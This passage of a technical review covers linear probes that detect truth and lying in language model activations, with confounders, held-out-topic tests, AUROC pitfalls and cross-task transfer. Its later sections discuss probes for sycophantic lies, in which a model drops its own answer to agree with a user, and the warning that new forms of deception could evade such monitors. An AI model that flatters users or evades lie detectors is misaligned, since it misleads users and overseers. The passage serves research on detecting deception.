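The experiment does not show how much of the fall is due to the probes' reliance on probability. Typing errors could make true and false statements almost equally improbable, so the probes could no longer use probability to tell them apart. Testing this would require the gap in log probability between true and false statements after each alteration, but the paper reports only average perplexity.

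### Matching probability or reversing its link to truth

The effect of this gap on a difference-in-means probe can be worked out from the model of activations used earlier. Suppose that raising a statement's log probability by one unit shifts its activation by a vector *v*. For a dataset in which half the statements of every topic and polarity are true, the probe's direction is

θ = 2*g* + 2(*w*₊ − *w*₋)*q* + (Σ *w*ₖΔₖ)*v*,

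where *g* is the general truth direction, *q* the polarity-sensitive one, and *w*₊ and *w*₋ the shares of affirmative and negated statements. Δₖ is the average log probability of the true statements in group *k* minus that of the false ones, and *w*ₖ is the group's share of the data. The last term vanishes if Δₖ is zero in every group, or if positive and negative gaps cancel.

Negation makes some of the gaps negative. If log probabilities have a similar spread in both groups, the gaps for city statements are 3.2 for affirmative statements and −1.6 for negated ones, so equal numbers of each leave an average of 0.8. The equal split therefore removes three-quarters of the unwanted term. Using twice as many negated statements as affirmative ones would remove the rest, but *w*₊ − *w*₋ would then be −1/3, which brings *q* back into the direction. Keeping the two polarities equal and reducing the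 gaps is better.

Exact matching is impossible for facts the model predicts well. If the true answer has a probability of 0.8, no false answer can have more than 0.2, so the log probabilities differ by at least ln 4, or 1.4. This minimum is far less than the difference of 6.7 between Peru and Kenya. Comparing total log probabilities is better than comparing perplexities, because a perplexity ratio of 1.1 allows a much larger gap in total log probability for a long sentence than for a short one.

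Choosing plausible false answers can also upset the balance of answer words. Servedio and colleagues found that models gave some values low perplexity whatever the subject, so those values would appear too often in false statements. One solution is to keep shuffling the true answers, as described earlier, so that the answer words stay balanced, but to choose the shuffle with the smallest total gap in log probability.

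Another option is to add topics where the link between truth and probability reverses without the word "not". Common misconceptions are one source, because a false claim that people often repeat can be more probable than the correct one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* produces a similar reversal with example answers in the prompt.

Whichever method a researcher uses, they can check the result by calculating the AUROC of the log probabilities for truth, separately for each topic and polarity. This shows how well a probe could do from probability alone. The most informative test pairs are those in which the false statement is more probable than the true one. If these made up 15% of a test set, a probe that always chose the more probable statement would be right on 85% of all pairs but wrong on every one of these.

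## Testing on topics the probe has never seen

A probe can do well on every topic in its training data without learning anything the topics share. Suppose a language model had no general truth direction, only separate features for distinguishing true from false statements about cities, about chemical elements, and so on. A difference-in-means probe trained on six such topics would learn the sum of the six features, which would work on all six topics.

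### One feature per topic

Let *f*ₖ be the feature for topic *k*, and suppose the six features have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the topics are equally large and half the statements on each are true, the probe's direction is

θ = (2/6)(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*₆).

A true city statement lies at *m* + *f*₁ and a false one at *m* − *f*₁, where *m* is the topic's mean. The other five features are at right angles to *f*₁, so they don't affect the difference between true and false city scores. True city statements score 1/3 above the topic's mean score and false ones 1/3 below it, and the same holds for the other five topics. On a seventh topic with its own feature, true and false statements have the same average score, and the AUROC is 0.5.

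Balancing true and false statements within each topic does not prevent this, because each feature tracks truth on its own topic. A random split does not reveal it either, since the held-out statements come from the same six topics.

Summing the features makes the probe less accurate on each topic, because only one of the six features is relevant to a given statement and the other five add noise. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the gap between true and false scores, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by a factor of √6. A probe for cities alone with a gap of 6 standard deviations would be 99.9% accurate, but the six-topic sum would be 89% accurate on cities. If a probe's accuracy on one topic keeps falling as other topics are added to the training data, the probe may be summing features.

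Real models probably have both kinds of feature. Bürger and colleagues found a feature specific to cities, and Ying and colleagues found domain-specific truth directions even after removing 21 general ones. But their ordinary probes transferred perfectly between the same domains, so a model can have such features without a probe depending on them.

If the shared truth component has length *g* and each topic-specific one has length *f*, then, up to a constant factor, a true statement scores *g*² + *f*²/6 above the midpoint on a training topic, but only *g*² on a new one. The probe therefore loses a seventh of this margin on a new topic when the two lengths are equal, and 60% when *f* is three times *g*. Measuring this loss requires testing the probe on a topic it was not trained on.

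### The held-out-topic procedure

A held-out-topic test has five steps:

1. Set one topic aside completely, including its negations, compound statements and translations.
2. Choose the layer and any other settings using only the remaining topics. To do this, leave out each of them in turn, train on the others, and take the layer with the best average result.
3. Train the probe at that layer on all the remaining topics, and fix its threshold using the same data.
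4. Score the topic from step 1 once, and report both the AUROC and the accuracy at the fixed threshold.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each topic as the test topic.

With six topics and five candidate layers, this means training 150 probes to choose the layers and six more for the final results. The model needs to process each statement only once, so most of the extra work is fitting small classifiers.

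Step 2 matters because the best layer can depend on the topic. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared several measures computed from a model's activations and found that layers 30 and 31 were best at detecting errors in mathematics, while layers 14 to 16 were best for history and counting. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest score on the test topic is using that topic's labels to make the choice. *LUMOS* (2026) instead chooses the layer by its AUROC on a development set that contains none of the test statements. In a held-out-topic test, the development set must also exclude the held-out topic.

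Choosing the layer with the best test score can also inflate the reported accuracy, because some of that layer's lead may be chance. On a topic with 164 statements, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If ten layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the ten would score about 3.6 points too high on average. In practice, layers share many of the same errors, so the bias would be smaller.

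Choosing the threshold in step 3 can leak information in the same way. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which studies how typing errors affect probes, leaves out each of 29 datasets in turn and always uses a threshold of 0.5. It argues that tuning the threshold on the omitted dataset would test the probe and a calibration method together. Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's own mean and put the threshold at zero, so their accuracies depend on the test set's average activation but not on its labels.

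Holding out a topic doesn't repair a flawed training set. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* points out that, with essay collections, a probe can still learn a shortcut in training, but the shortcut then lowers its test score. Holding out a topic also doesn't expose a shortcut that every topic shares. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three subjects came from the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

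### Results on held-out topics

Azaria and Mitchell made the held-out-topic test central to their method in 2023. The table shows their classifier's accuracy on each held-out topic, using the layer with the highest average accuracy for each model. It also shows results for a classifier of the same design trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

| Topic left out | LLaMA-2-7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | BERT |
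|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 81% | 54% |
| Inventions | 89% | 73% | 55% |
| Companies | 87% | 81% | 55% |
| Scientific Facts | 83% | 68% | 53% |
| Animals | 78% | 61% | 52% |
| Chemical Elements | 69% | 62% | 56% |
| Average | 83% | 71% | 54% |

Azaria and Mitchell identified the best layers from these same test results. The leak appears to have been harmless, because for both models, choosing the layer by its average on any five of the topics gives the same layer for the sixth. (This check is not completely clean, since the probes tested on those five topics had the sixth in their training data.)

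One suggested reason that accuracy differs between topics is that the models' training data contained more about cities and companies than about elements and animals. Another may be that the three topics with the highest accuracy in both models (cities, inventions and companies) all include statements that match something with a country, such as a city's location, an inventor's home or a company's headquarters. When cities are left out, the probe can still learn from the other two topics how a model represents a correct match with a country. Leaving out all three together would test this explanation, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

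*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* uses the same classifier but pools the topics and draws its test statements at random instead of holding topics out, so its results do not show that a probe works on a new topic.

Bürger and colleagues ran a stricter version of the test on LLaMA3-8B. They trained probes on equal numbers of statements, both affirmative and negated, from each of five topics and tested them on a sixth. The accuracies below are averages over 20 training runs with different random samples, and the last column gives the standard deviation between runs.

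| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 0.7 |
| Bürger and colleagues' method | 93.9% | 0.2 |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 0.4 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 6.4 |

A probe that only added up unrelated topic-specific features would score about 50% here, so these six topics must share a truth-related feature. The top two methods differ by no more than the variation between training runs, so we can't tell from this test which is better. Contrast-consistent search, which learns from pairs of opposite statements without labels, varied far more between runs, and some of its runs may have found a direction that reflects something other than truth.

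The standard deviations also don't measure how results would vary with other topics, because all 20 runs use the same six. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, for example, report poorer transfer between topics for several last-token probes, including Bürger and colleagues' method. Their task was harder, because the probes also had to recognise statements about invented things as neither true nor false.

### A correct ranking with the wrong threshold

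The averages combine two different kinds of error. On inventors, Bürger and colleagues found that the truth direction itself failed to separate true from false statements accurately. On cities, the AUROC was 1.0 and only the threshold failed. The classifier labeled about 200 of the 748 false city statements (about 27%) as true, including "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia," and its accuracy was about 87%.

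A probe can rank every true statement above every false one and still make 200 errors, because a statement's score depends partly on its topic. Suppose that on the training topics, true statements score about 1 and false ones about −1, so the probe labels anything above 0 as true. If the average activation for cities lies 0.9 further along the truth direction, true city statements score about 1.9 and false ones about −0.1. A little noise then puts many of the false ones above 0, even if they all still score below the true ones.

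Assuming that the scores are normally distributed gives an estimate of how far off the threshold was. Since 27% of the false statements scored above the threshold, it was about 0.6 standard deviations above their average score. An AUROC that rounds to 1.00 requires the average scores of true and false statements to be at least 3.6 standard deviations apart, so the midpoint between them is at least 1.8 above the false average. The threshold was therefore at least 1.2 standard deviations too low. With the threshold at the midpoint, the same direction would have been at least 96% accurate.

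Negated city statements and negated Spanish translations had the same problem. With logistic regression, the threshold failed less often and the direction more often. Bürger and colleagues suggest this is because logistic regression learns the direction and threshold together, while their method finds the direction first. Learning them separately seems to give a direction that transfers better but makes a good threshold harder to find.

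We can use labels from the new topic to correct the threshold, but then we are no longer testing the probe on an unseen topic. For example, Azaria and Mitchell raised their threshold for sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, choosing it on 30% of those sentences and testing on the rest. If a probe will be used on unlabeled text, we should expect the lower accuracy measured at the original threshold.

### AUROC within each topic

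AUROC can also mislead if a researcher calculates it over several topics at once. In one example, a score is 1 for every city statement and 0 for every element statement in the earlier 80/20 dataset, which has 500 statements on each topic. In a second example, the dataset has 250 true and 250 false statements on each topic. A probe ranks every true statement above every false one within each topic, but it also scores every city statement above every element statement. Both datasets have 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of one true and one false statement.

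| True statement | False statement | Pairs, 80/20 dataset | Topic-only score | Pairs, balanced dataset | Perfect within topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | City | 40,000 | tie | 62,500 | right |
| Element | Element | 40,000 | tie | 62,500 | right |
| City | Element | 160,000 | right | 62,500 | right |
| Element | City | 10,000 | wrong | 62,500 | wrong |

A tie counts as half a correct pair. In the 80/20 dataset, the topic-only score gets 160,000 + 40,000 = 200,000 of the 250,000 pairs, for a pooled AUROC of 0.80, although its AUROC within each topic is 0.50. In the balanced dataset, the probe gets 187,500 pairs, for a pooled AUROC of 0.75, although its AUROC within each topic is 1. The topic-only score therefore has the higher pooled AUROC, even though only the probe is useful for telling true statements from false ones.

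*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a general formula for this, in a study of predicting whether a model's attempts at a problem will succeed. With topics in place of problems, it is

AUROC (pooled) = λ · AUROC (within topics) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (between topics),

where λ is the share of true–false pairs in which both statements are on the same topic. For the 80/20 dataset, λ is 0.32. For *K* balanced topics of equal size, it is 1/*K*, so with six topics only a sixth of the pooled AUROC depends on the ranking within topics. A probe that ranked all six perfectly, but whose scores for different topics did not overlap, would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.58.

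Published results on related tasks show the first effect. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests a detector of unsupported statements on text from six language models, whose error rates range from 9.3% to 55.8%. The AUROC is 0.924 when the text from all six models is pooled, but averages 0.896 when calculated separately for each model. The paper attributes the difference to the varying error rates, which allow a detector to improve its pooled score by recognising which model wrote a text.

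*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) makes a finer comparison, between correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Several established methods give every answer to a question the same score, so their AUROC within questions is always 50%, however high it is overall. On one dataset, the AUROC of the detector HARP also dropped noticeably within questions, which suggests that HARP relied partly on differences between questions.

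The most fine-grained version of this test compares the probe's scores for a true and a false statement about the same fact. The result is the share of facts for which the true statement scores higher. Both statements have the same subject, so the subject's obscurity can't affect the comparison. This test requires a dataset that contains both statements for each fact.

Topics with fewer statements give less certain results. With 82 true and 82 false statements, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.025, so a difference of 0.03 between two topics of that size could easily be due to chance. Reporting the AUROC for each topic, along with the average and the lowest value, shows the typical result and the worst one. In *Latent Undertow*, however, only 7 of the 29 datasets contain both labels, so AUROC is undefined for the rest.

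### Classifiers that see only the topic or the words

Simple baselines can expose a confounder if they use the same training and test statements as the probe. The simplest is a classifier that receives only the name of each statement's topic. On a random split of the 80/20 dataset, it is 80% accurate, so a probe has to beat 80%. If the classifier scores 50%, differences in the share of true statements between topics can't explain the probe's result. On a held-out topic, the classifier can't tell statements apart, so its AUROC is always 0.5. This baseline can't detect shortcuts within a topic, such as an answer word that occurs mostly in true statements.

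A classifier that sees only the words can pick up differences in vocabulary. Researchers often use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that are common across the dataset. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), such a classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of activation probes for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were supposed to detect answers that flatter the user, but most of their performance could have come from vocabulary.

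*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reported the opposite result. Its word classifier, trained on synthetic text, did much worse than the probe on separate evaluation sets. This gap is better evidence for the probe than a similar gap on a random split, because words that happen to predict the labels in one dataset often don't in another.

If a word classifier matches the probe, a shortcut is available, but the probe may not use it. If the classifier fails, it may have missed something more complex, such as how probable the whole sentence is. Classifiers that use richer text representations detect more, and in *PARALLAX* (2026) they outperformed one method of detecting false model output on two datasets. But the model that produces these representations may itself have learned facts, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the dataset is flawed. BERT's 54% on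 Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics is easier to interpret, because a classifier similar to their probes could barely find in BERT's representations whatever the probes used on those topics.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Azaria and Mitchell did this for OPT-6.7b. Their classifier was 86.4% accurate on its own training data with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones, which suggests it could memorise some of the labels but not most of them. This check can't show whether the probe relies on topic, because shuffling labels across the whole dataset removes any link between topic and label along with the link between truth and label.

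Shuffling labels only within each topic solves this problem. In the 80/20 dataset, 80% of the city statements would still be labeled "true", but they would be chosen at random. A probe trained on these labels can learn the topic but not truth. The table shows its expected accuracy on held-out statements with their real labels, assuming it learns everything it can from its training labels.

| Training labels | 80/20 dataset | Balanced dataset |
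|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across the whole dataset | 50% | 50% |
| Shuffled within each topic | 80% | 50% |

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on a different problem. Its probes predict whether pasting an activation from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Pasting succeeds more often for activations from early positions in the chain, so the paper also trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position and subtracted their AUROC from that of the real probes. The difference was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes had learned more than position. For a truth probe, a positive difference would show that topic isn't the whole explanation. Sentence probability still could be, because shuffling labels within topics also breaks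 the link between probability and the labels.

Shuffling the test labels without retraining is much less useful. *PARALLAX* does this 30 times for each probe and treats an average AUROC near 0.5 as evidence that the signal is genuine. But random labels give an average of 0.5 for any set of scores, including those of a probe that detects only topic. The spread of the 30 values does show how high an AUROC chance alone could produce.

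Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

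| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is far better at memorising words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the model represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Choosing a truth probe's layer by accuracy alone could similarly favour layers where names are easy to identify.

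For a truth dataset, a researcher could give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. If each city's statements are all in either the training set or the test set, every test city is new. Any probe should then score about 50% on the random labels, and memorised cities can't explain its accuracy on the real labels. Countries still appear in both sets, so random labels for countries are the more useful control.

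Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that was 94% accurate at predicting parts of speech and 74% accurate on the control task. This made it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe, since the activations also contain the words' identities. Giving each topic one random label would raise the same problem, because activations reveal the topic so clearly that almost any probe would learn those labels, including one that ignores topic when trained on the real labels.

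## How far a variety of topics carries a probe

A probe trained on five topics can classify simple statements on a sixth with more than 90% accuracy. But that test uses only short factual sentences, and much of what language models write looks different. Judging a sum, a summary or an exam answer is a different task from judging "The city of Lima is in Peru", because the model has to calculate, compare the summary with a passage or relate the answer to a question. Researchers disagree about whether training on more varied data reveals one truth direction that works across tasks as well as topics.

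### From one dataset to forty-one

Many early probes were trained on a single dataset. A popular choice was TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with a misconception. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B-chat and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks: giving short answers to questions, summarizing news and completing short texts. They then trained new probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks, keeping the three test tasks out of the training data.

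| Method | TruthfulQA | Other tasks, trained on TruthfulQA | Other tasks, trained on 41 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference in means | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Retraining the whole model | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on the other tasks, and worse than asking the model whether an answer was correct. Training on a wider range of data raised their accuracy by 15 to 20 points and made them more accurate than asking the model. The difference-in-means probe did better still with Mistral-7B, at 77.1%.

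The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14, but ten examples from each dataset (about 400 in total) worked about as well as 800 from each (more than 30,000). This fits the earlier calculation for difference-in-means probes, in which adding topics averages out topic-specific features but adding statements on the same topics doesn't.

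GPT-4 wrote the false answers for four of the eight test datasets and some of the training datasets, while the true answers came from the original data, so a probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing instead of falsehood. This does not explain the overall result, because the difference-in-means probe averaged 69.4% on those four test datasets and 71.5% on the four that already included wrong answers. It may explain why logistic regression rose from 64% to 90% on the XSum summaries once the training data included examples from every test dataset.

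The test tasks also differed from the training data more in form than in topic. Two of the eight test datasets contain short answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The training data included versions of both collections in which GPT-4 had expanded the short answers into full sentences. The experiment therefore measures transfer to new tasks but does not isolate transfer to new topics.

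### Two yardsticks for transfer

A year later, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to the opposite conclusion. They used seven datasets:

- Natural Questions and SimpleQA, with general factual questions;
- TriviaQA and SQuAD, with questions about a passage;
- BioASQ, with biology questions;
- SVAMP, with simple arithmetic problems;
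- GSM8K, with harder mathematical word problems.

One language model answered the questions and another judged the answers, so the probes learned to predict whether the first model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but poorly between most other pairs of datasets, including those with biology or mathematics.

To find out whether a mixture would help, Azizian and colleagues held out each of seven tasks in turn and trained a probe on the other six. On the held-out task, the probe always did substantially worse than one trained on that task. A more complex classifier, with 16 small networks and a component that chose between them, did no better. They conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

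On average, the probes trained on six tasks accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the incorrect ones. Since they rejected the other 66% of incorrect answers, their accuracy on data with equal numbers of each would be (52 + 66)/2 = 59%.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a success with numbers that look rather similar. Its probes were trained on simple statements from the six topics that Bürger and colleagues had used, then tested on several kinds of question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the model answered TriviaQA questions 20 times each, and 55.3% of its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the incorrect ones, which would be an accuracy of 64% on balanced data.

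So one paper counts 59% as a failure and the other counts 64% as a success. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the 59% is an average over seven tasks, including mathematics, while the 64% comes from factual questions alone. The papers also use different standards for transfer. Azizian and colleagues compare a probe with the best one they could train for the same task, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. A probe with a useful but imperfect general direction would fail by the first standard and pass by the second.

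The strongest evidence for transfer in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* comes from test data balanced within topic, which meets the stricter standard. The researchers took 50 exam questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and paired each question with one right and one wrong answer. Probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs on these questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. One possible reason is that the model has learned the simple facts well but hasn't learned many of the facts behind the MMLU labels, which makes those labels noisy training data.

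The same probes also transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to summaries, where an answer is correct if it agrees with the text. As a check, the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones and trained probes on statements about animal classes. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes depended on something the model had learned.

The paper concludes that more capable models have more consistent truth directions, but its evidence comes from tests on negation, not question answering. Probes trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones had an AUROC above 0.5 on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Part of this trend may come from the choice of layer. For Llama-3.1-8B the researchers used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity-sensitive direction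 was about as strong as the general one in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Probes trained a few layers later in Llama-3.1-8B might have scored above 0.5 on more topics.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are right, because activations contain some directions that track truth in every domain, others that track it in a few, and others that track it in only one. If so, poor transfer from one domain to another shows only that a probe missed the general directions, and domain-specific directions may exist even when transfer is good.

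They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true or acceptable claim |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

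Ethical truth differs slightly from the others because the probe classifies a moral verdict. The user describes an action, and the reply calls it wrong or not wrong.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitional truth, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. Most of these claims differ in subject and wording, so this is a stronger result than transfer between claims about cities and claims about chemical elements.

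In the first kind of lying, sycophantic lying, the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. For the honest counterpart, they used the same question and biography but had the user favour the model's original answer. Subject matter therefore can't predict the labels, because every question appears under both.

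For the other kind of lying, they took true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell and told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labeled true statements as lies in this setting because the user expects false ones.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, which means they barely worked on sycophantic lies. The pretend-dishonesty labels are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on them. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes mostly stopped separating true from false statements under the pretend-dishonesty prompt. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonesty data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary claims, so it tended to rank them backwards.

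The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional claims reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. For two Qwen models, the probes' directions moved apart in the same way only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the size of the effect depends on how they fitted the probe.

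### What joint training recovered

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all domains, including both kinds of lying. On each domain, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on individual domains fail to find it.

However, Ying and colleagues scored the joint probe by five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest, with a different fifth held out each time. Every domain was in the training data each time, and they report no test of the joint probe on a domain left out of its training. A probe that merely added up separate features, one for each domain, would pass the cross-validation too. They suggest that the general direction may be such a sum, and they warn that new types of deception could evade even a broadly trained probe.

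The reversed labels add another difficulty, because a direction that always ranked true statements above false ones would do well on ordinary claims but badly on the pretend-dishonesty data. To succeed on both, the joint probe has to respond to the combination of a statement's truth and the prompt around it, so its direction can't be a pure truth direction, one that separates true statements from false ones. It may represent something closer to whether the model is doing what the user expects.

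### Comparing the directions themselves

Both sides also compare the directions their probes learned, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. For most pairs of tasks, Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal. TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

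"Near-orthogonal" is too strong for the upper part of that range, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. If activations varied equally in every direction, even a cosine of 0.2 would be far above chance.

Activations don't vary equally in all dimensions, so a low cosine between two probes doesn't necessarily mean that they transfer poorly. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The data barely change in the remaining dimensions, so a probe's weights there can be almost arbitrary without affecting its scores, but those weights still affect the cosine. Ying and colleagues found in their study that the cosine between probes from most pairs of domains was near zero, even for pairs with almost perfect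 transfer.

They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = (*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B) / √((*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) · (*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)).

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite directions. The cosine weighted by Σ is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the first number accounts for most of the variance in each probe's output.

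In a linear fit across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine accounted for at least 95%.

Ying and colleagues leave the reason for such a close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, its scores are a close substitute for the true labels. The weighted cosine then in effect measures how well the other probe's scores agree with the labels, which is nearly what AUROC measures.

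The weighted cosine is a poor way to predict whether a probe will work in a new domain, because a researcher needs labeled data from that domain to train the second probe and could use the same data to test the first one directly. It is mainly useful for correcting conclusions drawn from ordinary cosines. Low ordinary cosines, like those in Azizian and colleagues' paper, don't establish that two tasks have separate truth directions. The paper's transfer tests are better evidence on that question.

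Another argument in the same paper has a similar weakness. Azizian and colleagues added the weights of seven probes, one for each task, and found that the sum did about as well as a probe trained on all seven tasks. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But adding seven copies of one direction gives the same direction, so the result is equally compatible with complete overlap.

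### What removing directions adds

If a model has both general and domain-specific truth directions, removing the general ones should expose the domain-specific ones. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. They then did the same for smaller groups of domains and finally for each domain alone.

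The first direction found using all domains ranged in accuracy from 85% (on logical claims) to 100% (on lies about insider trading). The next few were also accurate in every domain. After the researchers removed all the shared directions, those they found for single domains still worked well in their own domains but were mostly near chance in others.

The number of accurate directions at right angles that this procedure finds is a poor guide to how many distinct truth features a model has. If true statements averaged (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), a probe might use only the first number. Removing that number would leave the second, which separates the statements just as well, even though both could come from the same feature.

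In a second experiment, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then retrained the probes. Probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own domains, but each now transferred to only some domains, and which ones depended on what had been erased. The researchers also fitted a model of shared subspaces to these results. The largest shares went to subspaces common to three to six domains, rather than to one common to all.

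Like the earlier removal test on city statements, this shows that such directions exist, not that an ordinary probe relies on them. But directions shared by several domains affect what a held-out test can show. If four domains share a feature that a fifth lacks, a probe could train on any three of the four, pass a test on the remaining one, and still fail on the fifth. So passing a held-out test is good evidence only for domains that resemble the ones tested.

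The researchers also added the directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Most domain-specific directions increased this difference, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 makes the right answer only about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction came partly from data on sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction reduced the difference even more, so the result may reflect the mixture of training domains more than a property of general truth directions.

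### Harder tasks on a single topic

Most of these experiments change topic and task together. Poulis and colleagues kept the topic fixed and made the task harder. They started with simple statements about cities, added negations and conjunctions, and then wrote statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

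Probes trained on plain city statements transferred well to negated and joined ones in the middle and later layers. For probes trained and tested on counting statements with the same number of cities, the AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.75 with five, and almost all of the drop came with the third city. Two-city statements may have been easy because a model can check each city separately without counting. A probe trained on two-city statements scored only about 0.6 on five-city ones.

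The facts about city locations were the same throughout, so neither an unfamiliar subject nor missing knowledge of the cities explains the fall. Arithmetic probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three, and a probe trained on two operations reached only about 0.65 on three.

Adding topics to the training data would not help here, because even a probe trained on lists of five cities can't classify such lists reliably. The model may not have computed the count by the last token, which would leave little for any probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues leave comparing the probes with the model's own performance to future work, so it is unclear whether the probes or the model fail on these tasks.

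The layer also affects transfer between tasks. Probes can detect the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic statements only much later. If a researcher tests transfer between the two at a middle layer, it will fail simply because the activations there don't yet separate correct sums from incorrect ones.

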